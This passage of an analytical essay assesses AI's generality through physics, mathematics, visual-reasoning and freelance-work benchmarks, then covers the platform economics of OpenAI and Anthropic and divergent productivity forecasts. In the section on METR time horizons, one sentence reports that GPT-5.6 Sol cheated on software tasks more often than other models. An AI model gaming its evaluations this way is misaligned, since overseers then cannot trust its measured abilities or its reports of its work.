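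That answer is only partial, because choosing between kinds of AI is different from refusing to use it. Kapoor and colleagues say that protecting the status quo for its own sake stands in the way of "technology-enabled societal progress", citing resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice. They may be right about both. But calling something a bottleneck assumes that what it holds back should get through. A teacher who keeps AI out of a classroom because children learn by struggling with an essay may be protecting the purpose of the lesson. Bottleneck research can measure the delay such a refusal causes, but it can't settle whether the refusal is right.

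### What would count against the position

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough in AI should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, and that many readers find it almost tautological. A thesis like that is in danger of fitting any outcome. Their forecast of slow change is more exposed, and several things could count against it:

- Large productivity gains across most of the economy within a few years, including in heavily regulated fields such as medicine and law. More users or better test scores would not be enough.
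- A sharp fall in the time that institutions take to adapt. If regulators accepted simulations in place of some human trials by 2028 and new treatments reached patients much sooner, Kapoor and colleagues would have got the reform they want and lost the argument about pace.
- AI research that keeps accelerating after people have stopped directing it. In the Anthropic chart that Narayanan discussed, the highest level of automation was still at 0%.
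- A clear AI lead over trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that neither would happen. In May 2026, oliviahelens cited estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute that models had passed the median member of the public and would draw level with the best human forecasters by mid-2027.

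## How general the systems are, by the tests

The generality claim is that one system can do most kinds of cognitive work. Nobody has a complete list of such work, so every test covers a sample, and the result depends on who chose the sample and what they counted as success. The best model now gets nearly everything right on one test of expert calculation, but on a test of ordinary freelance projects, the best model still fails more than half the time.

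### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. It estimates that a world expert working without AI could do a typical one in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring fields would take considerably longer. Many of the problems adapt a published calculation to new conditions. One is based on a paper about a kind of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, and the task is to calculate the corresponding result in four dimensions. The solver has to find the paper, rewrite its equations and solve them numerically, taking care where ordinary methods fail.

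Each problem has a numerical answer that nobody could plausibly guess, so marking mostly means comparing numbers. The models worked as agents, with a computer but no hints. With web access, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of just over $2 a problem. Without web access it got 46. Many of the problems need formulas from research papers, so this score suggests that it has memorised a lot of the physics literature. The best open-weight model got 27.

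At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found the errors in their own solutions. Other tests have wrong answer keys too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers, so a perfect physicist would score only about 84% on them. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and found that models were already close to the top score.

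Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition. With 50 problems, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 90%. They also marked only the final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid.

A larger limitation is that physicists reach a calculation with a checkable answer only late in a project. Before that, someone has to propose a theory, find a question worth asking and turn it into something to calculate. Chandra and colleagues report that, in their experience, agents that propose their own problems dwell on details people would find uninteresting, and that when a problem proves too hard, agents are bad at switching to an equally interesting but simpler one. They have no measurements of either weakness and acknowledge that others may have had different experiences.

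### Open problems in mathematics

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point in mathematics to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems were for school students and had known answers. Over the next 16 months, AI helped to settle questions that had defeated professionals for decades:

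- In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.
- By July someone using Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.
- In September OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, which showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours.
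- In October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans covered it in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November.
- In November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

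The Jacobian conjecture is about formulas that move points around using only addition and multiplication. In one dimension, a formula that stretches every part of a line by the same amount must be a simple rule such as y = 2x + 3, and another simple rule, x = (y − 3)/2, undoes it. The conjecture was that in higher dimensions too, if a formula stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another formula of the same type can undo it. The counterexample is a formula in three dimensions that stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere but sends different points to the same place. Nothing can undo it, because there is no way to tell which of those points a result came from. To check this, a mathematician only has to calculate the stretch factor and put those points into the formula. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao called it extremely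 quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, estimates the size of the whole wave. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved within six months, which is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. djbinder also checked the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

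A fixed list of open problems includes the ones nobody has solved, whereas company announcements usually leave them out. In August, for example, OpenAI reported that an early version of Astra had solved ten open problems using about $2,000 of computing, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure doesn't cover problems the model tried and failed to solve. A commenter at Understanding AI guessed that the ten were at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI had tried. At the time, AI had solved three of the 50 problems on Epoch AI's fixed list.

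METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate at which people solve listed problems a "crude metric". Mathematicians now post twice as many papers in some areas as they did less than a year earlier, but the value of the extra work is hard to judge. Famous problems are also unusually well prepared, since mathematicians have already stated each one exactly and agreed that the answer matters. A count of solutions is therefore weak evidence of whether AI can find a good question.

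It can also be hard to tell how much of a result came from AI. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that need no expertise. In one, the model is shown a picture and has to count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four. Within a family, the names, objects or layout change but the task stays the same.

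Each model answered every question six times without tools. The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times. For a single question with c right answers out of six, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is:

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) ÷ (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

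A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 5 ÷ 15, or one third, on that question. The family's score is its four questions' scores multiplied together. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers therefore scores 96% by the usual method and 33% by the strict one.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the strict score they averaged 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92%. All five scored 100% when only one of the 16 answers had to be right. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently.

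This is only partly convincing, because a model can get one of the 16 right and still fail one of the four questions every time. Extra tries hardly helped GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 97.8% on one try and 97.9% when it needed only one success in four tries at the same question. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did much better because it kept failing the same few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times.

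Mistakes in reading images account for 73% of wrong answers, and they often involve counting, direction or partly hidden objects. More reasoning doesn't help much with these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model missed an important detail and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

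The exam probably makes the models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because its makers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong. Individual people without tools got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, less than the top models scored on the full set. People did worst on logic and mathematics and best on pictures, the reverse of the models. Nobody tested whether a person could get all 16 answers right. The exam is therefore good evidence that models and people fail on different kinds of questions, but it doesn't establish that models are less consistent.

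### From one step to a long task

Small error rates matter more when a job has many steps. Take another ten-step task in which every step must succeed and errors are independent:

chance of finishing the task = (chance of getting one step right)¹⁰

A system that gets each step right 97% of the time has about a 74% chance of finishing a task of ten independent steps. At 86% per step, the chance falls to about 22%. These figures are illustrative, not results from Humanity's First Exam, where 86% is the score for sixteen answers together.

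The calculation also assumes that no mistakes are corrected. If the agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, the 97% becomes 98.5% and the chance of finishing rises from 74% to 86%. For the less reliable agent, it rises from 22% to 48%. The chance of finishing therefore depends heavily on how easily an agent can spot its mistakes. A failed test alerts a coding agent to a bug, but an agent that miscounts the windows in a drawing gets no such warning.

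METR's "time horizon" is the best-known measure of the length of task a model can finish. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes. Leading models now often finish software tasks that take people a day. But a model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for most unattended work, and its horizon for near-certain success is much shorter.

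Cheating makes the horizon harder to measure, because the result depends partly on whether METR counts a run with cheating as a success or a failure. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other publicly available model it had run on software tasks in that setting.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing ordinary paid work. It uses 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

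An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three human judges each compare the result with the professional's version, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges assess the work as a whole because the researchers tried detailed checklists and found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

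In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Agents submitted empty files, drew a house that looked different from one view to the next, and in one case made an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. By summer 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

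Some of the increase probably comes from the software and resources the models were given. For its summer results, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would. It also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models. These changes make the later figures harder to compare with the 2.5%, but the improvement is no less useful, since a business can also pay for more computing or add a reviewing agent.

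People still have to do the judging. In one project, which included redesigning a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge who didn't open the 3D file would have missed this. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%, though the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order.

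Human judges can miss faults too. In the original study they spent about 11 minutes on each project, enough to notice an empty file but perhaps not to find a subtle error in an engineering drawing. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less often as the agents' work becomes more complex. Hidden faults therefore matter more now that agents score 41.3% than when they scored 2.5%.

At a rate of 41.3%, someone would still have to check an agent's work to find the 41 or so projects in every 100 that are good enough, so a firm couldn't simply hand that share of its freelance work to AI. The index also leaves out projects that involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and jobs that require teamwork, such as project management, so an agent could score 100% and still be bad at both.

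Time horizons don't predict which tasks of this kind agents can complete. The Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects took people longer. In minutes, agents finished some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music or try out a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. "Day-long tasks" therefore fairly describes what models can do in software, but it is a poor guide to other work.

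The tests also rank the models differently. Fable 5.2 leads the Remote Labor Index by a wide margin but came ninth on Humanity's First Exam, with a strict score of 74%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83% on the exam but completes about half as many freelance projects on the index. Models answer exam questions without tools or a chance to review their answers, so their scores barely reflect how well they check and revise their work. In simulated robot control, Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically for the job, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That result is surprising because the model is relatively weak at simple questions about pictures.

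In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. The freelance results fit that description quite well, since 41.3% is less than half but no longer far from it. Mollick excludes work with other people and the physical world, and notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

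### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, whose results people can check easily and clearly, and its performance on open-ended ones. Their first direct evidence is the pair of agent-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected in July. The physicists' complaints about agents' taste in problems and Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work also support this view. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the first round of trials covered 11 tasks and six models, and they answer "not yet" to whether AI could automate the work.

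Part of the gap may come from the tests. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers often choose tasks they can grade easily, and that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. Both practices raise scores on checkable tasks without making the models equally good at real work.

The Remote Labor Index is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that models improve quickly only where a computer can check the result. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months on tasks such as making advertisements, where a proof checker can't tell whether the result looks professional. Mowshowitz calls the latest rise "a large and important gain", but notes that Fable 5.2 still trails the cheaper Opus 5.5 on two other tests in which a judge evaluates finished work.

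A task can be open-ended because its result is hard to judge or because the worker has to decide what to aim for. Freelance projects are open-ended mainly for the first reason, and research is open-ended for both.

| Test | Who decides what to aim for | Who or what judges the result | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | The examiner | A comparison with a known number | 98% |
| Freelance projects | The client | People comparing it with a professional's work | 41.3% |
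| AI research papers | Largely the agent, within a set question | Expert reviewers | Both papers rejected |

The table is consistent with the view that models do worse when the goal is less definite, but it can't isolate the cause, because the research agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that completed only 8.3% of freelance projects. Fable 5.2 might do better at research too. Freelance scores have risen fast, which is a reason to expect improvement on work that is hard to judge, but a weaker reason to expect it on work where an agent has to recognise that its whole approach has failed.

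Showing that the gap is growing is also harder than showing that it exists. The scores come from different tests, so the difference between them means little. Once a model gets 98% of a set of physics problems right, that test can barely measure further progress. The measured gap between physics and freelance work will then shrink as freelance scores rise, even if models keep improving faster at physics. A better comparison would give successive models the same research projects, with reviewers applying the same standards each time, and checkable problems hard enough to leave room for improvement.

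## Who uses frontier models and who builds on them

No test of ability can settle the platform claim, which is that other people and firms build on frontier models. Economists look for four things in a platform:

- Outside developers: independent firms spend their own money on products that run on it.
- Complementary products: those products make the platform more useful, which attracts customers, who in turn attract more developers.
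- Switching costs: a customer who leaves has to rewrite software, retrain staff or move data.
- Profit: the owner keeps a good share of the money that others make.

Many businesses can build on a product and depend on it without any one supplier being able to charge high prices. Bakers make thousands of products from flour and couldn't work without it, but no mill can charge much more than its competitors. Microsoft earned very high profits from Windows for decades because programs written for it didn't run on anything else. Much of the argument about AI companies is about whether their customers can switch suppliers as easily as bakers can, or are tied to one as Windows users were.

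### A billion users, mostly not at work

In September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, about one in seven people alive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Gemini's includes people who open the app only once a month. Many people also use both products.

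OpenAI has just over 100 million paying users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's third-quarter results. That is roughly one for every twelve weekly users.

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) classified conversations on consumer accounts up to mid-2025. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, and programming was a small share.

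Anthropic's customers are different. In its September 2025 Economic Index report, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of use in Anthropic's own app and 44% of use through its API, which lets other companies' software call a model. Businesses using the API handed over the whole task about 77% of the time, compared with about half the time in the app. Both studies predate the strongest agents, so programming and delegated work probably make up more of the total now.

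### Why one survey finds 21% of firms and another 78%

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. The share that did ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed puts the share for the full second quarter at just over 21%. But *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The American Action Forum puts the US figure at 78%.

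Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. The Census Bureau gives a corner shop and a bank equal weight, and asks only about the previous two weeks. In its data to August, shown on Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, about a fifth of the smallest employers and more than a third of the largest used AI. If nine firms have five employees each, one has 100, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 69% of workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted firms by number of employees in Census data from around the end of 2025, and the rate rose from 18% to 32%.

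Surveys of workers give a still higher figure. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably did so even though their employer had not adopted AI.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a jump between the old adoption rate and the new one could come from the wording. But adoption was already growing before the change. Allen calculates that the rate rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

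The surveys agree much more closely on how heavily firms use AI. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all, and the executives in the four-country survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the New York Fed's August 2026 survey, described in Liberty Street Economics, 51% of manufacturers used AI, about double the share a year earlier, but most firms had made only limited investments in it. Most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Some of them may be wrong, as some factory owners were about electricity, but others, such as a roofing firm with four employees, may be right.

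The most useful finding for assessing the platform claim is that most firms adopting AI rent it from upstream providers and invest little capital of their own, according to a survey of American executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). Renting makes a firm dependent on an outside provider, though not necessarily on any particular company.

### How planetary is it?

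People use frontier models on every inhabited continent, but very unevenly. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft called the divide "widening" because the gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. But use grew by about 8% in both groups, so the ratio between them barely changed.

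The differences are larger for Claude, which people use more for work. In Anthropic's 2025 report, Singapore's share of Claude use was 4.6 times its share of the world's working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use per working-age person was therefore about 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. Chatterji and colleagues found that use of ChatGPT, which has a free version, was growing faster in lower-income countries.

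Rich countries differ much less from one another. In the four-country survey, Australia had the lowest share of firms using AI, at 59%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in mainland China, where people use Chinese models. Bratton's phrase "planetary-scale" fits the combined reach of all these systems, but not the reach of any single company's system.

### The builders

In October 2025, OpenAI said on the event page for its DevDay conference that 4 million developers had built with its models (OpenAI, 2025). That count presumably includes students who once made a toy app, so customer spending is a better guide.

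Anthropic's prospectus for its November stock-market listing has the best spending data. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to the end of September, up from 950 a year earlier. These customers supplied 74% of revenue and about 40 million smaller ones supplied the rest, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. That averages about $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. So a tiny minority of customers use Claude heavily, while most use AI lightly, like most firms in the surveys.

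The share of this that comes through other companies' products is harder to establish. Customers who pay by usage supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some are software companies that put Claude inside their own products, but others are large businesses whose staff use Claude directly. The 79% is therefore closer to an upper limit on that share than an estimate of it.

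Some companies sell complementary products. The consulting firm PwC packages Claude into work for its clients, and Spellbook sells contract-review software to lawyers. Sacra, citing a Forbes report, says Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, Claude for Legal. This is a familiar danger of building on someone else's platform, since platform owners have often copied their developers' best products. But a developer who depended on Windows in the 1990s could not have switched so easily.

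### Who keeps the money

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). All three also compete with Anthropic. Amazon and Google own stakes in the company and supply much of its computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so they can earn money when Anthropic buys chips, when it sells Claude and when its shares rise.

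In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 58% of its revenue. This includes training and research as well as the cost of serving customers. A business that paid over half its revenue to suppliers that also sold its product alongside rival ones would not look much like the owner of Windows. The cloud companies may have a better claim to be the platform.

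OpenAI and Anthropic both grew quickly in the third quarter, with very different results:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | $10.9 billion loss | About $2.5 billion profit |
| Sales through partners | Only OpenAI's share, in some cases | Counted in full |

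The adjusted results exclude staff pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion at OpenAI, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's adjusted result also excludes charitable contributions. Without these adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

The last row matters when comparing revenue. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of sales costs. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains this practice. Under the other method, which leaves out Amazon's share, Anthropic would record $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, but the first method makes a company look bigger.

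The same choice of method explains a $20 billion gap between two of OpenAI's revenue figures. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that in October the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, well below the figure it had given investors a month earlier. Axios reported that month that the higher figure had included partners' sales in full.

Annualised revenue is an informal measure that usually extends a recent period's sales over a year, so one good month can inflate the figure for the whole year. OpenAI's was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below its internal expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. With a reported $130 billion on its balance sheet, it could continue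 at that rate for nearly three years.

### Will the spending pay?

The technology writer Ed Zitron has argued for years that the market for products built on frontier models won't last. In *The Subprime AI Crisis*, a 2024 essay, he compared AI to the cheap mortgages that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that software companies were building products on models that OpenAI and others sold at a heavy discount, that losses would eventually force prices up, and that customers who had seen little benefit would then refuse to pay.

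Some of the evidence since then supports this. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies balking at their AI bills in June. It cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported cost savings below 10%. Sam Altman called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Even on the adjusted measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from about $1.50 in the second.

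Anthropic is the strongest evidence against Zitron's argument. At the end of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, even though prices fell. Sacra reports that price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but revenue rose by $5.4 billion overall. The latest Opus model also cut customers' cost per task by 40% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Anthropic, at least, has not needed the price increases that Zitron expected to drive customers away.

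Customers' payments had covered most of what Anthropic spent, so investors had not simply been paying for the computing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

But past growth doesn't guarantee that Anthropic can make its future payments. By November it had committed to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, overwhelmingly computing, through 2045. Of the $630 billion in contracts that Tully counted in the original filing, 70% by value could not be cancelled. About $70 billion of the larger total falls due in the year to September 2027. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar it spends on computing, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue that year, roughly three-quarters more than its current pace. It could do that, having just grown by 47% in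 three months. Whether it can meet commitments that run into the 2040s depends on prices and competitors, which nobody can forecast that far ahead.

OpenAI's loss includes the cost of research and training new models, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI loses money each time someone uses ChatGPT. But the company can't become much more profitable by stopping training, because its customers would leave for newer models. How long it has to keep paying for training depends on how easily customers can switch.

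### Can any one company become the platform?

Switching between models currently looks fairly easy. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and move work between them when a new release does a particular job better. Suppose a software firm spends $2 million a year on one model and a rival charges 30% less for the same quality. If rewriting and retesting its product costs $200,000, the firm recovers that in four months. Anthropic has made switching easier by publishing the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to data and tools, which OpenAI also supports. OpenAI had a flat autumn after testers disliked GPT-6.2, which suggests that having a billion users does little to protect a company whose latest model disappoints.

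Customers can also avoid depending on closed-model companies by using open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by some months. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its own model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. American hosting companies run the later Kimi K3 on servers in the United States, so customers can use it without sending data to China. Amazon released its own open model, Ergo, in December.

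Few Americans have turned to open models so far. Carollo and colleagues cite data from 2026 in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open models, and fewer than 6% of businesses in another dataset used services associated with them. But open models have become much more popular on routing platforms, which send each request to the model the customer chooses. Customers of these platforms tend to be technically skilled and use AI heavily, and Carollo and colleagues think others may follow them.

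Open models can also limit prices even if few customers use them. If a good-enough open model costs little more than the electricity and chips that run it, the seller of a closed model can charge extra only for what its model does better. That extra can still be large. Anthropic charges five times as much per word for Fable 5.1 as for its smaller Sonnet 5.5, because the best model is worth the higher price for some work.

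The companies are trying to make it harder for customers to leave. OpenAI lets other firms offer their apps inside ChatGPT, so users could attract apps and apps could attract more users, which is what made phone app stores so profitable. Anthropic sells a service that runs customers' agents and stores their work in progress. A firm with hundreds of agents on that service would have far more to move than a firm that only calls a model with a few lines of code. If these products succeed, switching providers could become harder even while the models remain easy to replace.

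Anthropic doesn't seem to be relying on the kind of position Microsoft had with Windows, where each new version didn't need to be the best operating system in the world. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

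## Why forecasts of economic growth differ so much

In 2024 two papers used the same formula to forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity over ten years. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper that first circulated in 2024, arrived at 0.66%. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, arrived at 6.8%, about ten times as much. American total factor productivity normally grows by about 1% a year, so Acemoglu expected AI to add roughly eight months of ordinary progress over a decade, and Aghion and Bunel expected nearly seven years of it. (Daron Acemoglu and Philippe Aghion have both since won the Nobel prize in economics.)

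### The formula

Both papers treat the economy as a long list of tasks, such as answering a customer's complaint or laying a pipe. They then multiply four numbers:

gain in total factor productivity = share of GDP from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks worth automating × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of total costs

The reasoning comes from Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under the theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy gains in proportion to how much it was already spending on that task. Suppose firms spend 2% of GDP on bookkeeping and AI cuts the cost by a tenth. The same people and machines can then produce about 0.2% more overall. The theorem holds for small changes in an economy where markets work well.

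The formula needs its last number because AI mainly saves labour, which is only part of a task's cost. If wages make up 53.5% of the cost, a 27% saving on labour cuts the total by about 14%.

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a comparison that the centre updated in November 2026, sets the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
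| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

Acemoglu's calculation is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. No input differs by more than a factor of three, but all of Aghion and Bunel's are larger, and the differences multiply. Replacing Acemoglu's 20% with 60% raises the forecast from 0.66% to 2.0%. Also replacing 23% with 50% raises it to 4.3%, and using a cost saving of 40% instead of 27% raises it to 6.4%. The larger labour share brings it to 6.8%.

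### Where the four numbers come from

The largest disagreement is over how much work AI can affect. Acemoglu's 20% comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who judged task by task whether a language model could greatly reduce the time needed. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that jobs require. That method is likely to give a higher number, because AI may have an ability that a job needs, such as reading comprehension, without being able to do much of the job. The 60% is also a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP.

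The task-by-task method fits the formula better. But its ratings depend on how much extra software people build around the model, and 20% is at the low end of the resulting estimates. The ratings also date from 2023, before models could work as agents for hours.

Both papers take the share of tasks worth automating from a study of computer vision, software that recognises things in images. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that, at the prices of the time, American firms would profit from using it for only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that figure to the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that this amounts to assuming AI will not get cheaper. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, the share rises to about 50% in ten years, or about 80% if they halve each year.

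Aghion and Bunel have the better argument here, because prices have fallen. Even 50% may be too low for language models. A bakery that wants a camera system to inspect its loaves has to pay someone to build it, but it can rent an existing language model. However, a task can be worth automating for years before anyone automates it, and the formula includes the gain as if every firm had already done so.

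The estimates of cost savings come from a handful of trials. Acemoglu averages a 14% gain in customer support and a 40% gain in professional writing to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel get an average of 40% because they use a later figure of about 25% for customer support and add a trial in which programmers gained 55.8%. Acemoglu left that trial out because its task was so narrowly defined.

With so few trials, one more can change the result a lot. Frey cites a trial in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. Adding it would lower Aghion and Bunel's 40% to roughly 25%. A good trial of the latest coding agents could easily raise it again.

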